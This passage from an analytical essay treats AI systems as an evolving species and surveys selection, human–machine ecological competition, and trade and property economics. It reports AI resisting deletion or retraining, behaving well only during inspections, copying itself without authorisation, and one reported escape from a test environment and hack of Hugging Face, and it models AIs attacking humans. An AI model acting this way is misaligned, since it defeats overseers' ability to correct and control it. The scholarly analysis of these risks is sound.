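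The Exes form an ecology. Some defend territory near the Sun, others set off for nearby stars, and parasites evolve to live off larger minds. If a mind falls behind its neighbours, another will probably eat it, taking its materials, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thinks this could routinely happen to humans who stay too long on slow-moving Earth.

Swan (2015), in *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence*, imagines a wider mix of ordinary humans, people with brain implants, uploaded minds, corporations and several types of AI. Swan expects machines to think differently because they never had to find mates or win status. Some differences are already visible. A contract written in code carries itself out even if circumstances change and a person might break it. A machine can also remember every detail of an old offence for ever, whereas people forget, which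 gives offenders a second chance.

In a 2024 talk, Mustafa Suleyman suggested thinking of AI as a "digital species", though he told his audience not to take the phrase too literally. Taking it literally would require a test for what counts as a species of machine.

### Copying, inheritance and success

For software, it is more useful to ask whether natural selection acts on a population than whether the population is a species. Biologists often define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and this definition doesn't work for software. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: members of the population must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must leave more successors than others.

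AI systems already show variation, inheritance and selection, at least loosely. Companies sell models that behave differently, a new model reuses much of its predecessor's data, code and methods, and customers adopt some models and abandon others. A lineage is a family of AI systems that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a training recipe, and pass their behaviour on to successors. Lineages are the nearest thing machines have to species, but they differ from animal species in several ways.

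| | Animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Slow, with small random errors | Fast and usually exact |
| Source of new traits | Mutation and sex | Mostly design and retraining |
| Inheritance | Almost entirely from parents | From any system that somebody can imitate |
| What an individual learns | Its genes don't pass it on | Successors can inherit it directly |
| Individuals | One body each | Copies that people or machines can pause, edit or merge |

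Some of these differences speed up evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, quotes the AI researcher Luc Steels, who finds the potential speed "deeply alarming" because machines can inherit acquired traits and don't have to wait for lucky mutations. Exact copying slows evolution, because selection can't act on differences among ten thousand identical copies of a model until somebody changes some of them.

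Animals also have drives that machines may lack. *Instrumental succession* argues that natural selection shaped every creature with a brain to serve reproduction, whereas engineers make AI for other purposes. A population of machines could therefore meet Lewontin's conditions without any of its members wanting to survive. Wheat has spread over much of the world because people like bread, and a chatbot can likewise spread because people like using it.

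### Why selection might favour selfish machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that evolution will make the most influential AI systems selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

He begins with variation. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so he expects many kinds of AI instead of one that suddenly outgrows the rest. That expectation is less reliable in an intelligence explosion, because a lead of a few months might let one lineage displace all the others. Even without such a lead, millions of agents could be copies of the same few models.

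Hendrycks then argues that each generation of AI will resemble the one before. Evolution doesn't require exact copying, so it is enough if developers reuse a design or one AI imitates another. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that AI companies borrow improvements from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. They think natural selection is much weaker when lines of descent are mixed or broken in this way. But bacteria evolve very effectively even though, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, they swap genes all the time. The objection mainly shows that machines won't evolve the way animals do.

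The next premise is that selfish traits help an AI spread. Of two equally useful systems, the one that is harder to switch off will probably last longer. An AI that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes make more money. Companies that require their AIs to obey the law may lose business to those that don't. Hendrycks also argues that competition has already reduced safety. IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while its successors learned for themselves and became much harder to understand.

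Competition can also reward care. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become very safe, partly because passengers and regulators notice crashes. Boudry and Friederich, who use aviation as one of their comparisons, argue that a ruthless market is not the same as blind selection. Much depends on what buyers can see. Gray Swan's public tracker of how often AI models cheat lets customers choose honest ones, but a model gains no advantage from honesty that the tests can't measure.

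Hendrycks argues that the forces that make animals kind to each other won't make machines kind to us. One such force is reciprocity, or returning favours. People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them, and machines far more capable than people might have as little reason to cooperate with us. This argument applies only once machines no longer need human help, and even a much weaker party may have something worth trading.

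Another is kinship. By a standard result called Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so helping has to bring the sibling more than twice what it costs the helper. Two identical copies of an AI would have an r of 1, which gives them every reason to help each other. Hendrycks points out that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and asks us to consider how we treat cows.

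Hendrycks measures an AI's success by how far its information spreads, and much of the information in a language model comes from human writing. By that measure, humans and AIs are related. This might not protect us, since a machine could preserve human writing without preserving any humans.

Competition between groups wouldn't favour machines that cooperate with humans if groups made up only of machines did better than mixed ones. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop but can be merciless towards other troops. Hendrycks also doesn't trust very intelligent machines to become good by reasoning. Reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the machines would have to act on them. If each of these had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be only 34%. For example, a machine that concluded it should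 maximise pleasure might replace humans with beings that experience pleasure more efficiently.

### Dogs, cats and machines that go feral

The most serious objection is that people control which machines reproduce. Dogs descend from wolves through selection and meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but for much of their history breeders killed aggressive animals or stopped them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses, a broad one that includes breeding and a narrow one that covers only blind selection in the wild. AI development fits the broad sense, but his prediction that machines will be selfish depends on the narrow one.

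Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI is still domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. A domesticated machine can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed machines as weapons. Domesticated machines belong to the hierarchical model, because their breeders rank above them. They would become a separate species in the full sense only if they went feral.

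Boudry accepts that this would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature.

How much control breeders need depends on how strongly selection works against them. The Price equation, a general description of evolution that Hendrycks relies on, separates the two forces:

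Change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much a system's successors differ from it in that trait. The first term is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers any change in the trait between a system and its successors, including changes from retraining.

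Suppose half of all AI systems cut corners and the other half don't. Corner-cutters finish jobs sooner, so each leaves 1.2 successors for every one a careful system leaves. Selection alone raises their share from 50% to about 55% in one generation and 86% in ten. Now suppose developers catch and retrain a tenth of the new corner-cutters in every generation. Retraining outweighs selection at first, but the corner-cutters' share settles at 40%. To eliminate them, developers have to retrain more than one in six each generation.

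Catching one in five corner-cutters would therefore be enough, unless half of them behave well during inspections. In that case, developers would retrain only one in ten, and the share would settle at 40% again.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry worry about failures of this kind. In a 2026 paper, they warned about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that AI is much further from the ecosystem scenario than they think. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge very complex systems by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare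 but catastrophic failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts this but points out that dog breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Dogs, however, can't work out what a breeder wants to see and fake it, as an AI might. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. They are right, but the selfishness could have come from training, and in the example above it makes no difference why the first corner-cutters cut corners.

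The two sides also disagree about how close machines are to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. Boudry thinks that people confuse the lasting drives of animals with the narrow, temporary goals of programs, and that an AI nobody is using will stay idle indefinitely. A reader countered with an autonomous system, running OpenAI models, that escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By the reader's account, it kept moving its operations between public services over a weekend without human help. This doesn't prove that the system wanted to survive, but a machine that is only pursuing a task can behave much as if it wanted to.

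Boudry and Müller's group agree on the most important precaution, which is to restrict AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves, and Müller's group wants complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Such control would be hard to reconcile with open models, which anyone can download, alter and copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators also need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require it.

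Boudry finds some comfort in biology even if machines go feral, because parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory. He expects tame AIs to help us hunt the wild ones. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas a machine with its own power supply could outlive us. It would be more like a competitor, and competing species sometimes displace each other.

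### Room for both

Ecologists describe this kind of competition with the Lotka–Volterra equations, named after two scientists who developed such models in the 1920s. Let H be the number of humans and M the number of machines:

dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + aM)/K_H)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + bH)/K_M)

The left-hand side is how fast each population is growing. K_H and K_M are how many humans and machines there could be if each population lived without the other, and r_H and r_M are how fast they multiply when there is plenty of room. The coefficients a and b measure how much their needs overlap. Each machine uses up a times the share that one human needs, and each human uses up b times the share that one machine needs.

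Suppose there is room for 100 humans without machines or 1,000 machines without humans. Suppose also that each human takes up the room of half a machine, and each machine takes up the room of half a human. Then 200 machines take up all the room for humans. The machine population keeps growing past 200, because even 100 humans would take up the room of only 50 machines. The human population eventually shrinks to zero, even if no machine attacks anyone.

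If each machine uses only a twentieth of a human's share, both populations survive. Neither is growing or shrinking when H = 100 − 0.05M and M = 1,000 − 0.5H. Putting the second into the first gives

H = (100 − 0.05 × 1,000)/(1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = 50/0.975 ≈ 51

and M ≈ 974. So there are about half as many humans as there would be without machines, while the machines hardly notice us. Humans survive in this example as long as each machine uses less than a tenth of a human's share, because 1,000 machines then can't use up all 100 shares.

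The growth rates don't affect these results. Machines that copied themselves a thousand times faster would reach the same numbers sooner, which matters mainly because people would have less time to respond.

The number of humans left depends on the total room that machines take from them. If there were room for 2,000 machines and each still used a twentieth of a human's share, they would use up all 100 shares and humans would disappear. But if the extra thousand lived off sunlight in space, which people on Earth don't use, the average machine would use only a fortieth of a human's share and about 51 humans would remain.

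These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what a and b would be, and they would differ between resources. Machines don't eat, but they need land for power stations and data centres. A wheat field stores less than 1% of the sunlight that falls on it as food, while solar panels turn roughly a fifth into electricity, so machines could get far more energy than humans from the same field. Human and machine needs probably overlap most in energy, because people need it for heating, transport and fertiliser. People also use a lot of computing power but, unlike machines, they could live without it. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the *Evolvable AI* paper's warning that a machine good at copying itself would sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive.

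The equations leave out the possibility that machines might grow better crops or invent cheaper sources of energy, which would make room for more people. They also leave out human responses, such as passing laws, buying land or fighting. A fall from 100 to 51 could mean starvation, or smaller families over several generations. The equations also treat all machines as alike, though a machine's values would help determine how much room it took.

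### Locusts

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He assumes human workers can't compete with advanced machines in the long run, but he thinks human values still might. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves what the parents care about. Machines could likewise do all the work on behalf of human values.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition could ruin this arrangement. In the first, everyone ends up worse off, as when two governments both cut welfare to pay for an arms race. Neither side wants the waste, so they can try to reach an agreement.

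The second is worse because some values may make a machine more likely to win. A machine that wants to fill the world with happy people can usually gather resources just as ruthlessly as one that wants paperclips, and then use them differently. Carlsmith's "locusts" are an exception because they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which no one who wanted the galaxy for anything else would do. No one can make a deal with locusts to avoid this waste, because consuming resources is their goal.

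How bad this would be depends partly on the physics of space travel. A sphere that is 1% wider has only about 3% more volume, so if two civilisations spread in different directions, a slightly faster one doesn't gain much. But if locusts can also take galaxies others have already settled, even a small advantage could be decisive.

Good agents may have other handicaps in competition. They might refuse to lie, use resources to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to consider whether their plans are right. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least to keep locusts from arising or growing powerful. This frightens him too, because someone would have to enforce the limits, and a body strong enough to stop locusts everywhere would look a lot like a gatekeeper.

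Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and beat their rivals, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. Such a world might be as varied as nature, with as much conflict. He still thinks it could easily be terrible, and that we shouldn't take the risk.

### Plankton and promises

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a talk in December 2025, he contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until it has all the power, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. In the first, everything depends on giving that AI the right values. People have thought much less about the second, and often assume that competition would strip every AI of any value that doesn't help it multiply.

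Millidge doubts that one kind of machine would replace all the others, because nature is fiercely competitive and still varied. Plankton species share much the same water and sunlight, yet none has replaced all the rest. When one kind becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. However, variety among machines wouldn't mean that they treat humans well.

His better evidence is that competition produced human beings, along with their affection, curiosity and sense of fairness. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, but they can keep cooperating only if they deal with cheats. Anger makes people punish cheats, and each generation learns how to behave through ideas such as honour and justice. Machines that faced the same problems might arrive at similar values. They might even cooperate better than people, because they could exchange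 thoughts directly, inspect one another's code and remember a betrayal for centuries.

Moravec made part of this argument in 1993. His Exes could keep track of billions of others, so a reputation for decency would be valuable and cheats would struggle to find partners. He expected each Ex to have a basic constitution that it rarely changed, even as it redesigned the rest of itself. Constitutions that served their owners well would spread, and would act as both DNA and moral code.

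According to Millidge, cooperation evolves only when the parties have roughly equal power and good memories, can both gain, and can communicate and catch cheats. After an intelligence explosion, machines might meet these conditions with one another, but humans would probably have too little power to qualify. An alliance of machines could keep all its promises to its members and still treat humans as humans treat ravens. Millidge answers that a party stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others combined, so the weak can band together. For humans this would work only if some powerful machines joined them.

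Even if machines did cooperate with us, cooperation chosen as a strategy is different from friendship. If they were kind to humans only because it benefited them, their kindness would last only as long as we were useful or dangerous. In the same way, a supplier who treats you well because you order every month may stop when you go bankrupt.

But human friendship also evolved because it was useful, and people still care for dying parents who can never return the help. Millidge's explanation is that working out when to betray someone takes effort, so we follow simple rules and come to value them. Suppose betrayal would gain 10 units in one deal out of a thousand. Checking every deal for such chances would gain an average of 0.01 units per deal. If each check uses 0.02 units, it is better to always be honest. If thinking takes a tenth of the resources, each check uses 0.002 units, and a machine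 that calculates does better than one that is always honest.

Superintelligent machines may be able to calculate each time whether to defect. Millidge admits that they might then have no values in the usual sense and would just keep checking whether it was time to defect, though the answer might always be no. He also notes that cooperating machines could merge into a single "super-mind", which would bring back monotheism. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a similar merger between humans and AI.

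For now, his advice is to make as many AIs as possible care about people, even if they disagree about much else, so that most of them have a reason to stop the few that don't care. This depends on developers giving machines good values before competition begins, and on those values surviving the competition. Hendrycks and Carlsmith both give reasons to fear that competition would erode them.

### Neighbours with nobody above them

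Power in such a society belongs to whichever populations control the most land, energy and computing power, and it can shift as alliances form and break up. Humans would be one of the weaker populations. They would be safest while the strongest machines were rivals and some of them sought human allies. If the machines all allied with one another, humans would be in much the same position as under a single ruler, except that no machine would have taken responsibility for their welfare.

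No machine would give orders to people, so people could make their own laws wherever they still had room to live. Machines might rarely interfere with them, especially if the machines preferred asteroids to farmland. But any population that could take people's land whenever it liked would still dominate them. Feral machines would have no owner to retrain or delete them, but competition would keep them from living as they pleased. A machine that spent time enjoying itself might fall behind its competitors and be eaten.

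In the Lotka–Volterra example, humans and machines don't need each other, and each would be more numerous without the other. Under Emerson's equation, neither therefore has any power over the other and their relationship is balanced, even while the machines are crowding humans out.

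## Trade and property between humans and machines

Trade would make humans and machines depend on each other. Machines that hire people or rent their land would be worse off if humans disappeared, as would people who buy what machines make if the two sides fought. How well this protects people depends on what they have to sell and how long machines have a use for it.

### Five cents an hour

People could have something to sell even if machines were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why with the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour away from her clients would cost her $500, so she hires Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage because she gives up less than Alice does by doing the return.

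In principle, the less able party can always sell its work at some price, but that price may be very low. If a machine bakes 100 loaves an hour at a cost of one dollar, each loaf costs one cent. A person who bakes five loaves an hour can still sell them, but nobody will pay more than a cent for each, so the person earns at most five cents an hour.

Five cents still buys five loaves, so this person is no worse off for bread than someone who bakes at home. But home baking takes flour, fuel and a kitchen, and the wheat has to grow on land that somebody owns. If machines want the same land and energy, their bids could push rents far beyond the 50 cents that a person earns in ten hours. Comparative advantage means that people can gain from trade compared with living off their own resources, but not that their wages will be enough to live on.

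The wage is low because the machine's time is cheap. If the machine could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines, and nobody could build another, its bread would cost $10 a loaf and the person could earn $50 an hour. The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, expects human work to keep its value for this reason.

Machines can copy themselves, however, so they wouldn't run short of time as Alice does. They would run short of chips or energy instead, and whether they would trade with people depends largely on which. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it will gladly pay people to look after its servers, because people don't run on chips and every hour of computing it spends steering a repair robot is an hour it can't spend finding primes. If it is short of energy, it would do better to make its own repairs and seize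 the power stations, because keeping people alive uses energy.

Human work might also keep some value because other people want it. As farming and manufacturing became more productive in the twentieth century, their share of the economy shrank. If machine-made goods become almost free, people may spend most of their money on things that still take human time, such as live music. But an audience earning five cents an hour couldn't pay for concerts out of its wages. People's incomes would depend far more on their property than on their skills. Someone who rents a small field to a machine for $20 a day would make as much as 40 bakers working ten hours each.

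### Who owns the land

Economists usually treat people as agents with wants of their own and machines as objects. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, instead describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply inputs to production, such as labour. He compares them to people and horses, who lived together in this way for centuries until tractors made horses useless on farms. By his count, human consumption took 68% of American spending in 2018, and investment, which he treats as what machines absorb, took 18%.

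Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, puts the idea into an equation. Output Y comes from land and other natural resources, T, together with the work of L_h humans and L_m machines:

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1 − α)

A_h is how much work one human does, A_m is how much work one machine does, and α is the share of output that landowners receive as rent. Each human and each machine needs a fixed amount of output to keep going. As in Thomas Malthus's theory of population, their numbers grow when their income is above that amount and shrink when it is below.

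For example, suppose landowners receive half of all output, a machine does four times as much work as a human, and each needs one unit of output. If T is 100, the land supports 100 people without machines. Once machines arrive, the numbers of humans and machines settle at levels that depend on how much of the land people own, with machines owning the rest.

| Land that people own | Humans | Machines | Total output |
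|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| Half | 93 | 218 | 311 |
| A tenth | 22 | 361 | 383 |
| None | 0 | 400 | 400 |

If people own all the land, machines allow the human population to grow beyond its original size, although wages cover only a quarter of what each person needs and rent must cover the rest. Korinek remarks that we could describe the machines in this case either as owned by humans or as "emancipated but broke". People need to own about 56% of the land to maintain their original population. If they own none of it, the economy is at its largest, but the human population falls to zero.

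Korinek concludes that if machines keep getting more productive, the value of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero, except in three cases: machines have no property rights, they have no use for any of the natural resources that go into the things people consume, or they need some good that only human labour can help produce. The second case looks unlikely while humans and machines both need land and energy, and an intelligence explosion would put the third at risk.

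The first exception may be stricter than necessary. If people in the example kept half the land while machines became twice as productive, the human population would rise from 93 to about 166, because rents would rise too. In an economy with many goods, machines might still bid up the price of whatever people need most. But a large and lasting share of the land would protect people much better than wages would.

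Keeping that share could be difficult. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out that machines could gain resources legally by being more productive or more patient, or illegally by cunning or force. Patience alone could erode people's share, even if no one cheated them. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth, people and machines both earn 5% a year on what they own, and people spend four-fifths of their earnings while machines reinvest everything. People would still own 67% after a century but only 4% after two, although they would be seven times richer than when they started.

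Korinek suggests paying everyone enough to live on, reserving some property for humans, or steering technology in a direction that suits people better. In his model, as the last row of the table shows, the economy carries on without human customers. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an economy that runs short of demand. The machines' owners want only 200 units of fish and coconuts in all, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle. The two cases differ in whose wants create demand. If machines are tools, the economy stops growing when their owners have enough, but it may never stop if machines have money and aims of their own.

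### Bosses among the machines

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of "ems", human brains scanned and run as software. Copying an em costs little more than a computer. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, someone will make another, so wages fall until they barely cover the hardware. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred of the most productive people.

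The ems are a separate, steeply ranked population. An em that pays for more hardware can run faster, so speed becomes a mark of status, and managers run faster than the ems they manage. A manager that runs ten times as fast as its ten subordinates can give each of them an hour of attention for every hour they work. With enough hardware, an em could closely supervise far more subordinates than a human manager can.

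Humans are outside this hierarchy and mostly don't give ems orders. Hanson expects them to retire and live on their investments, which would do very well because the em economy might double every month. If investments grew at that rate, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. People with no savings would depend on charity, family or the state. Even rich humans would find it hard to take part in business, because an em running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience a client's three-day wait to answer an offer as about eight years.

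Today's leading AI systems are not scanned brains, so Hanson's route to this society now looks unlikely. But his argument about wages applies to any worker that is cheap to copy. His book also shows that a multi-species society can contain a strict hierarchy within one species, so nearly every machine could have a machine boss even if no human does.

Tegmark's libertarian utopia also depends on people living off their property. Property boundaries divide the Earth into zones for machines, zones for people and mixed zones. Many people sell some of their land to machines for a permanent income. Machines soon own most of the world's wealth, but the people who sold to them live very comfortably. The arrangement lasts only as long as machines that could take the rest of the land choose not to.

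### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein use a simple game, with humans as one player and AIs as the other, to ask when such restraint would make sense. They assume that the AIs are moderately powerful, meaning very roughly as capable as humans. Such AIs might win or lose a war against humanity.

Under current law, an AI is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's goals would overlap by 80%, the owner has a strong reason to delete or retrain it. The AI has an equally strong reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once it is gone. Police and perhaps soldiers would take the owner's side, so the AI has to plan for opposition from humans in general. Humans and the AI can each ignore the other side or try to disable it permanently.

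| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Attacking is better for each player whatever the other does, because 5,000 beats 3,000 and 1,000 beats 0. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to delete them.

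In the game, a law against deleting AIs would let humans exploit AIs but not destroy them. If AIs that submit get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, both sides prefer this to war. But the result is fragile, because humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make submission worthwhile for the AIs and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. That is possible when a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 3,999. The AIs would also doubt the promise not to delete them, because humans could gain by breaking it.

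### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. Courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and the gains from many such deals would accumulate. They couldn't enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner might destroy the courts.

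In this model, each honest trade gives both sides 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. Trade makes peace the better choice for both sides because it creates value, whereas a ban on deleting AIs only moves value from humans to AIs.

This version leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. So if the chance of the relationship ending after each trade were above 0.06%, no number of trades would be enough. That chance might be tiny with billions of small trades a year, but it might not be with a few large ones.

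Trade also leaves war as a possible outcome. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, so the two have to trust each other. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade to each side and p the probability that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is the better choice if

p × V > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which gives p > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

When V is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. The required confidence falls to 50% when V is 6,000 and to 10% when it is 14,000. Peace is therefore weakest at the start, when neither side has much experience of the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could help, because granting AIs rights would show them that humans intend to trade.

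Some evidence suggests that trade prevents violence between people. A review that Salib and Goldstein cite counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the great powers of Europe traded heavily with one another before going to war in 1914. And in all these cases both sides were human, so neither could expect the other's work to become worthless within a few years.

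### When peace stops paying

As machines get stronger, attacking humans becomes more attractive to them. Suppose everything humans own is worth 3,000 to the machines. If they have an even chance of winning a war that would cost them 1,000, they can expect to gain 0.5 × 3,000 − 1,000 = 500, so they do better by staying at peace if trade with humans is worth more than that. If they have a 99% chance of winning and the war would cost them only 100, they can expect to gain 2,870. To prevent war, trade would then have to be worth nearly as much to them as everything humans own.

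A stronger party can have reason to keep the peace with a weaker one that is useful to it. Small cleaner fish swim safely into the mouths of predators to eat debris from their teeth, and a predator that swallowed one would lose a service it can't perform for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if humans have nothing left to offer. Machines might trade for human land and computers at first, but once they had bought what they wanted, only human labour could give them a reason to keep trading.

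The plan could fail even earlier if both sides knew when trade would end. Nothing would deter either side from attacking at the last trade, because there would be no future trade to lose. Expecting this, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every trade before that. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by assuming that nobody knows when trade will end. An intelligence explosion makes that assumption doubtful, since machines might be able to work out roughly when they would stop needing people.

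To keep the balance from shifting too fast, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their affairs private. They would also make contract and property rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous to humans. (They make no strong recommendation about votes.) These limits are sensible, but they weaken the comparison with companies, which are free to grow, found subsidiaries and keep trade secrets. Someone must also enforce the limits, so this multi-species society begins with a human government that has authority over the machines.

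Having more than two parties increases both the risk of conflict and the protection for human property. A company that deletes a troublesome AI keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so companies may start conflicts that humanity as a whole would avoid. But if ten machine populations own property under the same laws, one that seizes human land gives the other nine a reason to worry about their own. They might defend humans to protect themselves, or all ten might agree to share the land.

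If the two economies depended on each other so heavily that a one-sided attack would bring the attacker a payoff of only 2,500, peace would be stable even without new rights, as long as each side trusted the other. Machines might show that they can be trusted by letting people inspect their code. But they would also have options that fall between peace and war, such as lobbying for lower taxes on machines, buying up water rights or slowly raising the price of electricity. A side that can get most of what it wants in these ways has little reason to attack, and the other side may never find a good moment to resist.

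### Would property hold?

After the July 2025 workshop, Duvenaud wrote that the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and "hope property rights hold". The reasons for this hope are better than it may seem, but they don't apply in the cases that matter most.

Hanson has argued that powerful machines would respect human property for the same reason that young people respect the property of the old. The young could overpower the retired and take their houses, but the laws that protect pensioners also protect everyone else, and people fear what would happen if those laws failed. Machines that settled their own disputes in the same courts as humans would have a similar reason not to rob humans.

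One weakness of the comparison is that young people expect to grow old, and many love someone who already has, while machines will never become human. Machines could therefore agree on a rule that protects only their own property. People have often excluded other groups in this way. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could keep their assets. Hanson is right that this kind of robbery frightens others. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because debtors imprisoned by the Inquisition did not repay them. But the Inquisition continued, and the king and the nobles could do little to stop it.

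Even if machines never broke the law, people could lose most of their property by selling it. In Korinek's model, humans are safest when machines own nothing, which seems to conflict with Salib and Goldstein's model, where machines that can't own anything have a strong incentive to attack. One way to address both concerns is to let machines own money, chips and factories but reserve enough land and energy for humans, as Korinek suggests.

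A farmer who may sell land only to other humans will get a lower price than one who may also sell to machines, and the people in Tegmark's scenario live well because they sold to machines. A reservation protects future generations at the expense of current owners, who may vote to abolish it. It might be easier to forbid permanent sales but allow leases, so that people could collect rent without giving up the land. The machines would still have to hand it back when the lease ran out.

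### What money cannot replace

Secure property might not be enough for a good life. Two papers from 2026 examine this using the welfare theorems, economists' main formal argument for markets. The first theorem is that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets produce outcomes in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The second is that a society can reach whichever of these outcomes it prefers by redistributing wealth and then letting markets operate.

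In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) adapts the first welfare theorem to an economy in which AIs choose on people's behalf and can influence what people want. The usual proof still works if every aspect of autonomy that matters to someone's welfare has a price, belongs to someone by right or has institutional protection. It can fail if an AI shopping assistant buys things its owner doesn't really want, a company's AI changes customers' tastes, or buyers can no longer tell genuine certificates from forgeries.

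If the shopping assistant's estimate of what a purchase is worth to its owner is never off by more than $5, its choice can be at most $10 worse than the best one. It might overrate what it buys by $5 and underrate the best alternative by $5. The harm from an AI that changes what people want has no such limit, because economists measure harm by those same wants.

In a second paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) discusses the second theorem and calls some autonomy rights "non-fungible" because no amount of goods could make up for losing them. If a good outcome depends on such a right, cash payments can't bring it about, and an institution has to assign or protect the right directly. The theorem also requires a settled list of whose welfare counts, which is hard to keep when AIs can copy, merge or rewrite themselves.

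Income alone, however large, wouldn't free people from domination, which is a problem for every plan in which they live on rent or dividends. A family in Tegmark's human zone, for example, might receive $1 million a year and still have no protection against an AI that gradually changes its members' beliefs.

The definition of a non-fungible right is strict, and Perrier doesn't establish which rights meet it. People give up some freedom for money whenever they take a job or join an army. Fewer would sell the right to leave that job, and fewer still would let a stranger rewrite their opinions for a fee. If even one non-fungible right matters, a government that makes everyone rich still has to decide which freedoms to protect and find a way to enforce its decision.

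### Owners, tenants and customers

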